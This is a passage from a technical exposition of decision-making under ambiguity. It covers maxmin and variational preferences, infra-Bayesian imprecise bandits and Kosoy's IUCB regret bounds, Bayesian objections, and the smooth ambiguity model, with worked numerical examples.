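and the new upper bounds have the same exponential factor. For a single round with rewards between 0 and 1, t = 2 gives a factor of about 7.4. With an effective horizon of 100 steps, the same t gives e²⁰⁰, or more than 10⁸⁶, so an agent could never collect enough data. Reducing t to 0.02 brings the factor back to 7.4, but leaves an agent that is almost indifferent to risk in any single step.

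## Caution as the worst case over possible environments

The guarantees for risk measures assume that fixed probabilities govern the rewards and that the agent's hypotheses include the true probabilities. Learning theorists call the second assumption realizability. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that realizability is unrealistic for agents in the physical world, because an exact description of the world would have an astronomical number of states and its physics is far too complex for the agent to compute. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, add that the world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex. When every hypothesis is false, Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, and the agent can become confident in a bad model.

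An agent can avoid this by stating only what it knows. Appel and Kosoy describe a household robot that can predict fairly well how objects move when it pushes them. It can't predict how people will behave, partly because they may react to what the robot did earlier. A hypothesis can give exact probabilities for the objects and a set of possible distributions for the people, which is easier to get right than a complete model. If the robot picks the action with the best worst-case expected reward, it is still guaranteed to do at least that well on average, whatever the people do.

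There are other ways to relax realizability. One is to accept an error that grows with the distance between the world and the nearest model, but real approximations tend to be good in some situations and useless in others. Another is to let the rewards change arbitrarily between rounds, as in adversarial bandits. With very many arms, however, the rewards within each round must still follow a simple rule, such as being a linear function of the arm.

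### Maxmin expected utility

Economists reached a worst-case rule from axioms about preference. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler considered options, called acts, that give a lottery f(s) in each possible state of the world s. Their agent has a utility function u and a credal set C, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions over the states. It ranks acts by

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

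Requiring the set of distributions to be closed and convex loses no generality, because adding mixtures of distributions never changes the lowest expected utility. An agent that thinks arm U's probability is either 0.4 or 0.8 values every bet the same as if it also considered every probability in between possible.

Gilboa and Marinacci explain how the axioms differ from those of expected utility. The agent must still have complete, transitive and continuous preferences, and must prefer an act that is better in every state. Independence is required only for mixtures with a constant act, which gives the same lottery in every state. A new axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that if an agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either. An agent satisfies these conditions exactly when it maximizes worst-case expected utility for some u and C.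 C is unique, and it contains a single distribution only if full independence holds.

Weakening independence allows an agent to value mixing as a hedge. For example, an extra arm that pays 1 whenever U would have paid 0 has a worst-case value of 0.2, compared with 0.4 for U. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, it gets 1 with probability ½ whatever U's probability is, so the coin toss has a worst-case value of 0.5, more than either arm. An expected utility maximizer never gains from such a toss, because the expected utility of a mixture lies between those of its parts.

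Many people find the rule paranoid, because the agent plans for the probability that hurts it most without any reason to expect that one. Gilboa and Marinacci reply that the axioms don't require C to contain everything the agent considers possible. An agent might know only that U's probability is between 0.4 and 0.8, but act on the range from 0.5 to 0.7 because it is only mildly averse to ambiguity. It would then value U at 0.5. This makes the rule less extreme, but C then reflects both the agent's information and its attitude to ambiguity, and we can't separate the two from its choices alone. If C does contain every distribution that fits the evidence, the objection still applies. One compromise gives weight a to the worst case and 1 − a to the best. At a = ½, U is worth 0.6, the same as G.

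Truman Bewley proposed a weaker rule, under which an agent prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in C. Such an agent ranks both G and U above S, since even U's worst case of 0.4 is higher than S's 0.3, but it cannot rank G against U. The worst-case rule completes this partial ranking. Gilboa, Marinacci and two co-authors found axioms under which an agent has both rankings with the same C. It uses Bewley's ranking for comparisons that its information settles, and the worst-case ranking when it has to choose.

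### Charging for implausible distributions

A credal set has a hard edge. If C gives U a range of 0.4 to 0.8, a probability of 0.40 counts in full and one of 0.39 doesn't count at all. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini replaced the edge with a cost. Their variational preferences rank acts by

V(f) = min over P of { E_P[u(f)] + c(P) },

where c is a convex function whose lowest value is zero. A distribution with a high cost can lower the act's value only if its expected utility is very low. The maxmin rule is the special case in which c is zero inside C and infinite outside. Another special case, from Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's work on macroeconomics, starts from a reference model and charges for relative entropy, a measure of how far a distribution departs from it. That cost links the rule to entropic risk.

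Suppose an agent's best guess is that U gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and otherwise 0. The agent also considers other probabilities, and assigns each one a penalty. The penalty is zero from 0.6 to 0.8 and half the shortfall below 0.6 for probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. All other probabilities are excluded. The agent values U at the lowest sum of expected reward and penalty. This occurs at 0.4, where the expected reward is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.1, so U is worth 0.5.

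The size of the stakes now matters. The table multiplies U's reward by different amounts and leaves the costs alone.

| U's reward when it pays | Value under the maxmin rule | Value with the cost | Value with the cost, per unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 4.10 | 0.41 |

The agent ignores the ambiguity when the stakes are small and is almost as cautious as the maxmin rule when they are large. It prefers U to an arm with a known success probability of 0.45 when both pay 1, but reverses that preference when both pay 10. The maxmin rule forbids this reversal. Variational preferences allow it because they weaken independence further. When two acts are mixed with a constant act, the preference between them must stay the same if the constant act changes, but it can reverse if the mixing weights change. Gilboa and Marinacci find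 this reasonable because mixing an act heavily with a constant leaves very little uncertainty.

If the agent's utilities have no upper or lower limit, its choices determine the cost function. The cost of P is the largest amount by which the agent's value for any act exceeds the act's expected utility under P.

### Affine measures

Infra-Bayesian agents reason with imprecise hypotheses and judge policies by their worst-case expected value. Their basic building block, the affine measure, can express both credal sets and costs. Aryal and colleagues define it as a probability distribution μ over histories with a scale λ and an offset b, neither of them negative. It gives a reward function f the value

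λ E_μ[f] + b.

An infradistribution is a set of affine measures, and its value for f is the lowest of these values. A credal set is the case where every scale is 1 and every offset is 0. For variational preferences, the scale is still 1 but the offset is c(μ). Three affine measures are enough for the example with costs. One gives U probability 0.4 with offset 0.1, and the other two give it probabilities 0.6 and 0.8 with offset 0. A bet on U is therefore worth 0.5, the lowest of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Aryal and colleagues' program stores only corner points like these three, because the value of a mixture is never below the lowest value among its parts.

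Changing the scale gives a penalty that grows with the stakes, unlike an offset, which stays fixed. In a rule that Gilboa and Marinacci attribute to Chateauneuf and Faro, the agent divides each expected utility by its confidence in the distribution, which amounts to a scale above 1. With a reward of 1, a confidence of 0.8 in a probability of 0.4 gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, the same as with the offset. With a reward of 10, the scale gives 5 and the offset gives 4.1. Offsets are also used in the infra-Bayesian update, where they store the value of possibilities that an observation has ruled out.

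### Weighted mixtures and unweighted unions

An agent can combine imprecise hypotheses in two ways. Suppose one hypothesis puts U's probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.8. If the agent has reason to think them equally likely, it can form a weighted mixture, which Aryal and colleagues call a classical mixture. Nature picks one distribution from each hypothesis, and the agent averages them with its weights. The result is a range from 0.5 to 0.7, so U is worth

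½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.5.

With a weight of 90% on the second hypothesis, U is worth 0.58. If the agent has no basis for any weights, it can take the union of the two sets, called the Knightian mixture. U is then worth 0.4, the worst case across both sets. An agent can nest the two operations, assigning odds to some questions and declining to do so for others.

Putting every hypothesis into a single union can stop an agent from learning, because it can leave the agent no reason to try arms that might turn out well. Suppose U has a fixed but unknown probability of paying, between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst case over the union gives U a value of 0.4, so the agent plays G. The agent learns nothing about U by playing G, so it plays G forever, even if U pays 80% of the time.

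### The imprecise bandit

Kosoy builds that reason into the definition of regret. In an imprecise bandit, the agent picks an arm x in each round and observes an outcome y, which can contain more than the reward. A known function r(x, y) gives the reward. A hypothesis H assigns each arm a credal set H(x) of distributions over outcomes. Nature may draw the outcome from any distribution in that set, and its choice can depend on the whole history and on the arm the agent has just picked. The worst-case expected reward of an arm is

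ME_H[r | x] = min over ζ in H(x) of E_{y∼ζ}[r(x, y)],

and the best arm, x*_H, is the one with the highest such value. That highest value is the maximin value of H. The expected regret of a policy φ over N rounds is

N · ME_H[r | x*_H] − min over ν of Σ E_{φν}[r(xₙ, yₙ)],

where the sum runs over the N rounds and ν ranges over all the ways nature can behave without violating H. The agent knows a class of hypotheses but not which one is true, and wants low regret for all of them.

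If H gives the known odds for S and G and the full range for U, the maximin value is 0.6, which comes from G. Over a thousand rounds, the maximin regret is zero for always playing G, 200 for always playing U, and 300 for always playing S.

This is a weaker target than the one for adversarial bandits, which compares the learner with the best fixed arm given what nature actually did. But it lets Kosoy avoid assuming that similar arms give similar rewards. Her main example is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents make a steady average number of leisure trips but split them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, and they might all switch when a red light becomes slightly too long. A hypothesis specifies the average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the road that crosses both routes, but leaves the split to nature. Appel and Kosoy also justify the weaker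 target on the grounds that in some environments with many steps, any learner's regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Optimism about hypotheses, pessimism within them

In Kosoy's algorithm, imprecise UCB (IUCB), each hypothesis must be a list of unknown parameters that determines linear equations for each arm's expected outcome. The arm's credal set contains every distribution whose expected outcome satisfies these equations. If the agent observes only its reward, an equation fixes the expected reward exactly, so a hypothesis can't specify just a range such as 0.4 to 0.8, and the problem becomes an ordinary bandit.

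It does qualify if the agent can observe a little more. Suppose a lamp turns red or green whenever the agent plays U. The arm gives a reward with probability 0.4 under red and 0.8 under green, and nature can choose either colour on each play. The expected reward can still be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, but two equations now describe the arm. The agent knows the odds for S and G and has to learn the two probabilities for U.

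IUCB works in cycles:

1. It keeps a confidence set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. At first, the set contains every hypothesis in the class.
2. From this set it picks the hypothesis with the highest maximin value.
3. It plays the best worst-case arm under that hypothesis, again and again, and averages the outcomes.
4. It stops when the average is precise enough to shrink the confidence set substantially. The test multiplies the square root of the number of plays by the largest distance from any remaining hypothesis to those that match the average exactly.
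5. It discards hypotheses that are too far from matching the average, and starts a new cycle.

The agent is optimistic only in the second step, where it assumes that the most promising hypothesis is true. In the third step, it pessimistically judges each arm by the worst distribution that this hypothesis allows.

In the lamp example, the agent begins by assuming that U pays every time under both colours, so it plays U. If nature always shows red, the agent earns about 0.4 per round while it learns U's payoff probability under red. U's worst case is then at most about 0.4, whatever happens under green, so the agent switches to G and stays there. If nature always shows green, the agent learns that U pays 0.8 under green. It has no data on red and optimistically assumes that U pays at least as well there, so it keeps playing U and earns 0.8 per round, more than G's 0.6.

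The regret bound follows from the same reasoning. With high probability the true hypothesis stays in the confidence set, so the hypothesis the agent picks has a maximin value at least as high as the true one. If the outcomes fit the chosen hypothesis, the agent receives at least that value and has no regret. If the rewards fall short of it, the outcomes must violate one of the hypothesis's equations, and the agent can discard the hypothesis. Kosoy shows that the agent can discard hypotheses this way only a limited number of times before the remaining ones nearly agree about the arms it plays.

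### How fast IUCB learns

The general bound on expected maximin regret, without logarithmic factors, is of order

(R/S) Z² W^(5/6) √N + Z²C.

Here Z is the dimension of the parameter space, W is the number of independent equations per arm, and C is the difference between the highest and lowest reward. R measures how large the hypotheses' coefficients can be, after adjusting for the units used for outcomes and equations. Appel and Kosoy compare R to a condition number, which measures how much a calculation can magnify small errors.

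S is the sine of an angle and is unrelated to arm S. The equations for an arm define a flat surface, and the possible expected outcomes are the points where that surface meets the set of all outcomes. S is close to 1 if the surface cuts the boundary of that set steeply and close to 0 if the surface only grazes the boundary. When S is close to 0, a tiny shift of the surface can add or remove many possible expected outcomes, so a hypothesis whose equations are almost right may be badly wrong about the worst case.

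The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound, because IUCB only plays arms that are optimal under some hypothesis. However, the constants are very large. For the lamp example, Kosoy's results give S = 1 and R of at most 8. With the settings she suggests, her version of the bound for finitely many outcomes is still about 0.6 per round after a trillion rounds, while an agent that always played U could lose at most 0.2 per round.

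The regret can grow much more slowly, in proportion to ln N, when the class of hypotheses has a gap. Suppose the agent believes a false hypothesis that promises at least as much as the true one, and as a result plays an arm that isn't optimal. A gap of g means that every expected outcome the true hypothesis allows for that arm is at least g away from every one the false hypothesis allows, so nature cannot hide the mistake. The bound is then of order

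(R²/S²) Z⁴ W^(5/3) (ln N)/g + Z²C.

The lamp example has no gap. If red really yields 0.4 and the agent believes it yields 0.9, the agent can't discover the error while nature shows green. The error does no harm during that time, but nature can show green for any number of rounds before switching to red. There would be a gap if the best case of every inferior arm were worse than the worst case of the optimal arm, by the same margin under every hypothesis. The logarithmic bound also covers some repeated games between two opponents, for which the earlier bounds Kosoy cites grew as √N.

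Kosoy also proves that, for any algorithm, a bound of this type must grow almost as fast as 1/√S and at least as fast as the cube root of R. This is well below the R/S growth of the bound she achieves.

### Why floors are hard to learn

Hypotheses that an unpredictable arm's average reward is at least a certain amount often lead to slow learning, even though they are the most natural kind to state. Kosoy ran into this problem in early attempts to prove regret bounds, and this is why she insists on equations.

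Her lower bound involves outcomes in a D-dimensional ball of radius 1. Each arm is a direction, and the reward is the outcome's component in that direction. In the limiting case of her construction, every hypothesis is a half-space, meaning that it only says on which side of some plane the expected outcome lies. This amounts to singling out one arm and promising that its expected reward is at least −½. For D of at least 4, every algorithm has regret of order at least

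N^((D−3)/(D−1))

for some hypothesis. The exponent is 0.8 when D is 11 and 0.98 when D is 101. No exponent below 1 works for every D, although the hypotheses need only about D parameters.

A rough calculation gives the same rate. When the agent plays arm x, nature can return an outcome whose reward is about ε²/4 below −½. This contradicts only the hypotheses whose special arm lies within an angle of about ε from x. These make up a fraction of roughly ε^(D−1) of all hypotheses, so ruling out all the wrong ones takes about 1/ε^(D−1) rounds. Over N rounds, nature can therefore set ε to about N^(−1/(D−1)) and reduce the agent's total reward by roughly Nε² = N^((D−3)/(D−1)).

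An equation is easier to learn than a floor because outcomes can violate it in either direction, and because an average from one arm constrains the parameters that govern the others. Only rewards below a floor are evidence against it, and a reward just below it is very weak evidence.

With only three arms, floors aren't a serious obstacle. An adversarial bandit algorithm can try each arm and keep its regret to order √(KN) for K arms over N rounds, without knowing any equations. Floors become a problem when there are too many arms to try. It then helps to observe more than the reward, as with the lamp, which turns a floor of 0.4 into two equations. The agent can also record powers of the reward, so that hypotheses can specify its variance and other moments as well as its mean.

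### A general theory of learnability

IUCB covers one family of hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy also ask which classes of hypotheses allow learning at all, and answer with a robust version of the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for hypotheses with exact probabilities. The coefficient measures how well an agent can trade reward for information. Given a current estimate, a good way of choosing arms should, for each hypothesis, either earn nearly as much as that hypothesis guarantees or produce data that distinguish it from the estimate.

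The robust version needs a one-sided distance, because a hypothesis that permits more can always imitate one that permits less. Appel and Kosoy define the distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ as

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν),

where the D on the right is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the estimate is that U pays with probability 0.5, its distance to the hypothesis "between 0.4 and 0.8" is zero, since that hypothesis allows 0.5. The distance in the other direction is positive.

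In one form, the coefficient for an estimate M̄ is

min over p, max over M of { V(M) − E[f(a)] − γ E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] }.

The agent draws an arm a from the distribution p, V(M) is the maximin value of hypothesis M, and f(a) is the expected reward of the arm according to the estimate. The first two terms measure how far the arm's estimated reward falls short of V(M). The last term, weighted by γ, credits the agent for data that would expose a difference between M and the estimate. The main theorem uses a closely related form, the fuzzy coefficient, which uses the best γ for a given amount ε of estimation error. If the fuzzy coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can form good enough estimates, then its regret grows as N^q with q below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve this. The regret bounds are loose.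 When the coefficient shrinks as √ε, for example, the upper bound is about N^(3/4) and the lower bound is about N^(1/2).

Forming the estimates is harder than with exact hypotheses, because an estimate can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an arm whose reward is always 0.8. The hypothesis that the reward is at least 0.7 is true, and an estimate of 0.9 is consistent with it, but the agent will receive less than it estimated in every round.

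The algorithm imitates a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who wins money on average when the hypothesis is true and the market's odds contradict it. An additional, pessimistic bettor profits when the odds imply a higher expected reward than the agent receives. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, and the agent uses the odds as its estimate. A bettor who kept winning would eventually hold more than the total wealth, so the odds can't keep contradicting a true hypothesis or overestimating the reward. With a thousand hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the squared distances between the estimate and any true hypothesis add up to at most about 12, however many rounds the agent plays. Over a million rounds, the estimated rewards exceed the true expected rewards by at most 0.005 per round on average.

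An infinite class of hypotheses would need infinitely many bettors. Appel and Kosoy therefore cover the class with a finite number of hypotheses, and widen each one until it includes its neighbours. Widening wouldn't be possible if every hypothesis had to be an exact distribution.

For the linear hypotheses that IUCB handles, the new method reduces the factor Z² in the regret bound to Z, so the guarantee is ten times better with ten parameters. It also improves the known bound for robust Markov decision processes, in which nature picks the distribution of the next state and reward from a set. With m states, K actions, H steps and N episodes, the regret is of order

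H √(m³KN),

again without logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew as N^(2/3). With 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, and after putting the rewards on the same scale, the new bound becomes the smaller one after about 30 million episodes if we ignore constants and logarithms. The proof replaces every hypothesis with a simpler one that recommends one action in each state and states a floor for it. Floors are manageable here because the number of states is finite. The main drawback is computation. The algorithm isn't efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a similar √N rate.

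Their paper also answers part of the complaint about paranoia. Several imprecise hypotheses can be true of the same environment, and a regret guarantee for the whole class applies to each true one. The learner's average reward must therefore approach or exceed the highest maximin value among the true hypotheses. If the lamp on U is always green, the hypothesis that U pays with probability 0.8 under both colours is never wrong, so a learner with low regret must earn about 0.8 per round. The benefit depends on which hypotheses the class contains. An agent whose only hypothesis about U is the full range from 0.4 to 0.8 can play G forever with no maximin regret, even though U would have paid 0.2 more per round.

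## Caution about hypotheses under a single prior: the Bayesian and smooth ambiguity views

A credal set leaves open which of its distributions are more likely. A Bayesian fills this gap with a second-order prior, which is a probability distribution over the candidate reward distributions. If μ(P) is the weight on candidate P, the Bayesian values an option f at

Σ μ(P) E_P[u(f)].

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so this sum equals the expected utility of f under a single distribution, the weighted average of the candidates. With equal weights on 0.4 and 0.8, U is worth the same as G for a single round, as it was under the law-invariant rules. The agent differs from one that is sure of 0.6 only in what it learns. If U pays on the first play, the unsure agent raises its estimate for the next play to 0.67, while the sure agent keeps its estimate at 0.6.

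Some Bayesians conclude that an agent with these beliefs would be mistaken to strictly prefer G to U. Other theorists keep the second-order prior and let the agent dislike that prior's spread.

### The case that ambiguity aversion is an error

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object to weakening Savage's axioms to make the Ellsberg choices rational. They argue that an ambiguity-averse agent will sometimes avoid free information or let sunk costs affect its decisions, and that most economists would call both irrational.

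The first problem arises in a variant of the earlier hedging example. A fair coin again selects either U (heads) or the arm that pays 1 whenever U would have paid 0 (tails), but the agent can now take a sure 0.48 instead. Before the toss, a worst-case agent values the selected arm at 0.5 and accepts it. If the agent sees the coin first, it values the arm at only 0.4 after heads or 0.2 after tails, so it takes the 0.48 either way. It would therefore give up as much as 0.02 to avoid seeing the coin. A Bayesian who values U at 0.6 gains from looking, because playing U after heads and taking the 0.48 after tails is worth 0.54 on average.

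The worst-case agent could avoid the loss by sticking to its original plan and playing U after heads. But then, much like someone swayed by a sunk cost, it would be basing its choice on what it would have received after tails, which can no longer happen.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that the sets of distributions in this literature lack a useful updating rule, so the sets aren't beliefs in the sense economists need. They explain the Ellsberg choices as a good habit misapplied to the experiment. In ordinary life, the person who offers a bet can often influence the odds. Someone who suspects this in the three-colour problem will expect few black balls when black wins and few yellow balls when red or yellow wins. The usual choices then maximize expected utility, because the probability of black depends on which bets are on offer.

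*Knightian uncertainty*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues instead that the worst-case rule doesn't deliver the caution people want from it. In its main example, the agent must choose drawer A or drawer B without knowing which of two boxes it faces.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,300 (average $3) | win $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,500 (average $5) | win $10 |

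An agent that applies the worst-case rule to dollars compares $3 for drawer A with $2 for drawer B, so it picks A and loses $1,000 in 99% of cases. According to the essay, caution belongs in the utility function. A Bayesian might refuse to pay $1 million for a bet that returns $2,000,001 if a coin lands heads, and refuse the same bet on tails, simply because losing $1 million would be a disaster. The same Bayesian might accept both bets together, for a sure profit of $1.

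The drawer example is weaker evidence against the worst-case rule than it appears. A Bayesian who values dollars linearly and is more than five-sixths sure of facing Box 1 also picks drawer A, and a worst-case agent picks drawer B if its utility function is curved enough. The example shows that caution about hypotheses cannot replace caution about outcomes. The reverse is also true, because no utility function would make an agent that puts U at 0.6 prefer G to U.

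The essay's other example is harder to answer. A tennis match is over, and a friend has supplied a complicated logical sentence that is true exactly when Anabel won. If an agent reasons that the probability that she won must be either 0 or 1 and applies the worst-case rule to both, it will refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one in its favour. A defender of the rule has to explain why the agent may not use a set of probabilities that wide. A comment on a later LessWrong post, *communicating effectively under knightian norms*, suggests calling such doubts "model error" and quantifying them like any other uncertainty.

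### Replies to the Bayesian objection

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the usual models fail to show why the Ellsberg choices are rational, but he doesn't accept that ambiguity is therefore unreal. He notes that if ambiguity aversion is rational, people may just have to live with trouble with updating. He starts from Bewley's partial ranking and asks how an agent should choose when its reasonable priors rank the options differently.

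His example is a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. The evidence for each god is equally unclear, and the utilities are as follows.

| | The chosen god exists | A rival god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular life | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Life in the chosen faith | 9 | −11 | −1 |

Although any one faith might attract an agent that gives weight to the best outcome, picking a faith at random is worse than a secular life when there are more than 20 to choose from. Suppose the agent picks one of m faiths at random. If some god exists, its expected utility is 20/m − 11, which is below the −10 of a secular life when m is more than 20. If no god exists, it gets −1 instead of the 0 of a secular life. Choosing a particular faith doesn't help, because a faith beats a secular life only if its god has a probability above 5%, and more than 20 rival gods can't all be that likely.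 Nehring concludes that the agent should choose a secular life.

This argument uses no single prior, and it depends on how many faiths are available. Nehring accepts this dependence. In his view, a rational choice under ambiguity is one the agent can defend against the available alternatives, so it may violate the usual requirement of consistent choices across different sets of options. An agent that insists on consistency can end up with the worst-case rule, which he calls a "semi-rational" response.

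Gilboa and Marinacci object to the prior itself. Savage's axioms require people to adopt some probability but don't specify which one. In one example, a couple turn down an insurance policy because a website gives a much lower risk of heart disease than the insurance agent quotes. They later find more sites that support the agent's figure. If the couple had good reasons for the lower figure, others should share it. Economists use confidence intervals, which assign no probability to an unknown parameter, and Gilboa and Marinacci think the people in economists' models should also be free to reason without assigning one.

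In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. But credal sets have the same weakness, because an agent that can't justify a prior of 0.6 may not be able to justify a lower limit of 0.4 instead of 0.39 either. The coin toss is a more serious objection, since the agent that looks does worse by its own standard.

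### The smooth ambiguity model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, keep the Bayesian's second-order prior but change how the agent averages over it. Their agent evaluates an option in two steps:

1. For each candidate distribution P, it computes the option's expected utility, E_P[u(f)].
2. It applies an increasing function φ to each of these expected utilities and averages the results with the weights μ(P).

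The value of the option is therefore

V(f) = Σ μ(P) φ(E_P[u(f)]).

If φ is a straight line, this is the Bayesian rule. If φ is concave, a candidate with low expected utility lowers the value more than an equally likely candidate with high expected utility raises it. The agent then dislikes uncertainty about an option's expected utility, just as a risk-averse agent dislikes uncertainty about the option's outcome.

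Take u(x) = x and φ(x) = −exp(−10x), and suppose U's probability is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. Then V(U) is −½(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁸), or about −0.0093. This number is easier to interpret after undoing φ, which gives the known expected reward that the agent finds equally good:

−(1/10) ln(½e⁻⁴ + ½e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.4675.

G has only one candidate distribution, so its value is 0.6 for every φ, and S stays at 0.3. The agent ranks G first, U second and S last, as the worst-case agent does. But unlike the worst-case agent, it prefers U to an arm with a known probability of 0.45.

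Replacing the 10 with a general exponent α gives a dial for ambiguity aversion.

| α | Value of U |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 |

When α is small, the value is close to the mean minus α/2 times the variance of the candidate expected rewards, here 0.6 − 0.02α, so it approaches the Bayesian's 0.6 as α goes to 0. When α is large, e^(−0.8α) is negligible next to e^(−0.4α), and the value is close to 0.4 + (ln 2)/α, which falls toward the worst case of 0.4 as α grows. The known 0.45 is better than U once α exceeds about 13.8.

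Klibanoff and colleagues prove a general version of the second limit. They measure ambiguity aversion by −φ″(x)/φ′(x), which equals α for the exponential function. As this quantity grows without limit, with u and μ fixed, the agent eventually prefers whichever of two options has the strictly higher worst-case expected utility across the candidates to which μ gives weight. The version of their paper published in 2005 therefore describes maxmin expected utility as the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

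Short of that limit, the weights affect the value. If the agent puts only 1% on 0.4 and 99% on 0.8, U is worth 0.76 at α = 10, compared with a mean of about 0.80. The worst-case value remains 0.4 however small the weight on 0.4. A smooth agent can therefore consider far-fetched hypotheses without letting them dominate its valuation.

The agent also becomes more cautious as the stakes grow. If U pays 0.1 instead of 1, the agent values it at 0.058, close to the mean of 0.06. If U pays 10, the agent values it at about 4.07, close to the worst case of 4. Variational preferences behave similarly, because their penalties also stay fixed as the stakes change.

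Risk aversion depends separately on u. The agent with u(x) = x doesn't mind variable rewards as long as it knows the odds. With u(x) = x^0.4 and the same φ, the utility of S rises to about 0.62, while G and U keep their values because they only pay 0 or 1. The agent now ranks S first, G second and U last. It avoids variable rewards when it knows the odds, and avoids unknown odds even more.

### Second-order acts and the separation of belief from taste

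To justify the formula, Klibanoff and colleagues consider second-order acts, their term for bets on which candidate distribution is the right one. An example is a bet that pays 1 if U's probability is 0.8. A manager who has several experts' forecasts can think of these as bets on which expert is best informed.

The model follows from three assumptions. First, the agent maximizes expected utility with a function u when choosing among lotteries with known probabilities. Second, it maximizes expected utility when choosing among second-order acts, using its own weights μ and a possibly different function v. Third, it treats an ordinary option f as a second-order act that pays c(P) if the candidate P is right. Under each P, f is a lottery with known probabilities, and c(P) is the sure amount the agent would accept in exchange for it.

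With u(x) = x, for instance, U is worth a sure 0.4 under one candidate and a sure 0.8 under the other. The agent treats U as a bet that pays one of these amounts, depending on which candidate is right, and evaluates that bet with v. In general, c(P) is the sure amount whose utility u(c(P)) equals E_P[u(f)], so averaging v(c(P)) over μ gives the formula with φ(x) = v(u⁻¹(x)). If φ is concave, v is more concave than u, so the agent is more risk-averse about which hypothesis is right than about a lottery. It might give one expert a 20% chance of being the best informed, yet act more cautiously on that guess than on a 20% chance in a fair lottery.

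Klibanoff and colleagues also assume that u and v stay the same when the agent's information changes. The second-order prior μ then represents belief and φ represents taste, whereas a credal set can mix the two. An economist might want to know how the best employment contract changes when the worker becomes more ambiguity-averse than the employer while both have the same information. In the smooth model, the economist can change the worker's φ and leave μ alone.

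The curvature of φ can also vary with how well off the agent is. The exponential function is the only curved φ for which adding the same utility to every outcome never changes a preference. With φ(x) = ln x, an agent prefers a known 18% chance of 1 unit of utility to a chance that is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, although the second averages 20%. Adding a separate, known 50% chance of 100 units to both options reverses the preference, because it raises expected utility to about 50, where the logarithm is nearly straight.

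### Compound lotteries

A compound lottery is a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries. Reduction means replacing it with the simple lottery that has the same final probabilities. A defender of independence can reject this step in the Allais problem, and the smooth model relies on a failure of reduction.

Reduction would require the agent to value U like G, which means

½φ(0.4) + ½φ(0.8) = φ(0.6).

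With φ(x) = −exp(−10x), the left side is −0.0093 and the right side is −0.0025. The two sides are equal for every pair of candidates only if φ is a straight line. An agent with a strictly concave φ keeps its uncertainty about the hypothesis separate from its uncertainty about the reward, because multiplying the two sets of probabilities together would leave a single distribution over rewards, with no differences between hypotheses for φ to penalize.

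Keeping the stages separate makes their order matter. Strzalecki's *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion* (2013) shows that, of the ambiguity aversion models it studies, only maxmin expected utility implies indifference to when uncertainty resolves. Both rules can still lead an agent to avoid information in the coin-toss example. At α = 10, a smooth agent values the unseen coin's arm at 0.5, U at 0.4675 and the opposite arm at about 0.27. Like the worst-case agent, it takes the sure 0.48 if it looks and would give up some reward to avoid looking. A smaller α makes the agent less likely to avoid information, but an agent with any strictly concave φ will avoid it for some sure amount.

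### Epstein's thought experiments

Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, adds a second urn to the three-colour problem. The main urn holds one red ball and two others, each blue or green. A draw from the second urn, which later writers call the construction urn, decides the colours of those two balls. The construction urn holds one ball labelled r and two labelled b or g, in an unknown mix. If the draw is r, the main urn gets one blue and one green ball. If it is b, both are blue, and if it is g, both are green.

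People can bet on the colour or on the label. Someone who prefers red to blue because red has known odds has the same reason to prefer r to b, and someone who prefers blue-or-green to red-or-green should likewise prefer b-or-g to r-or-g. But when the three possible mixes are the hypotheses, bets on labels are second-order acts, for which the model assumes expected utility. It therefore rules out preferring both r to b and b-or-g to r-or-g. Epstein adds that the model gets the comparison backwards, because labels are more ambiguous than colours. Blue has a probability of at least 1/9, since r comes up a third of the time and a third of the balls are then blue, but b might have no chance.

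These bets matter because choices between ordinary options aren't enough to determine μ and φ. For example, if φ is linear, any two priors with the same mean lead to the same choices. The model's separation of belief from taste therefore depends on its assumptions about second-order acts.

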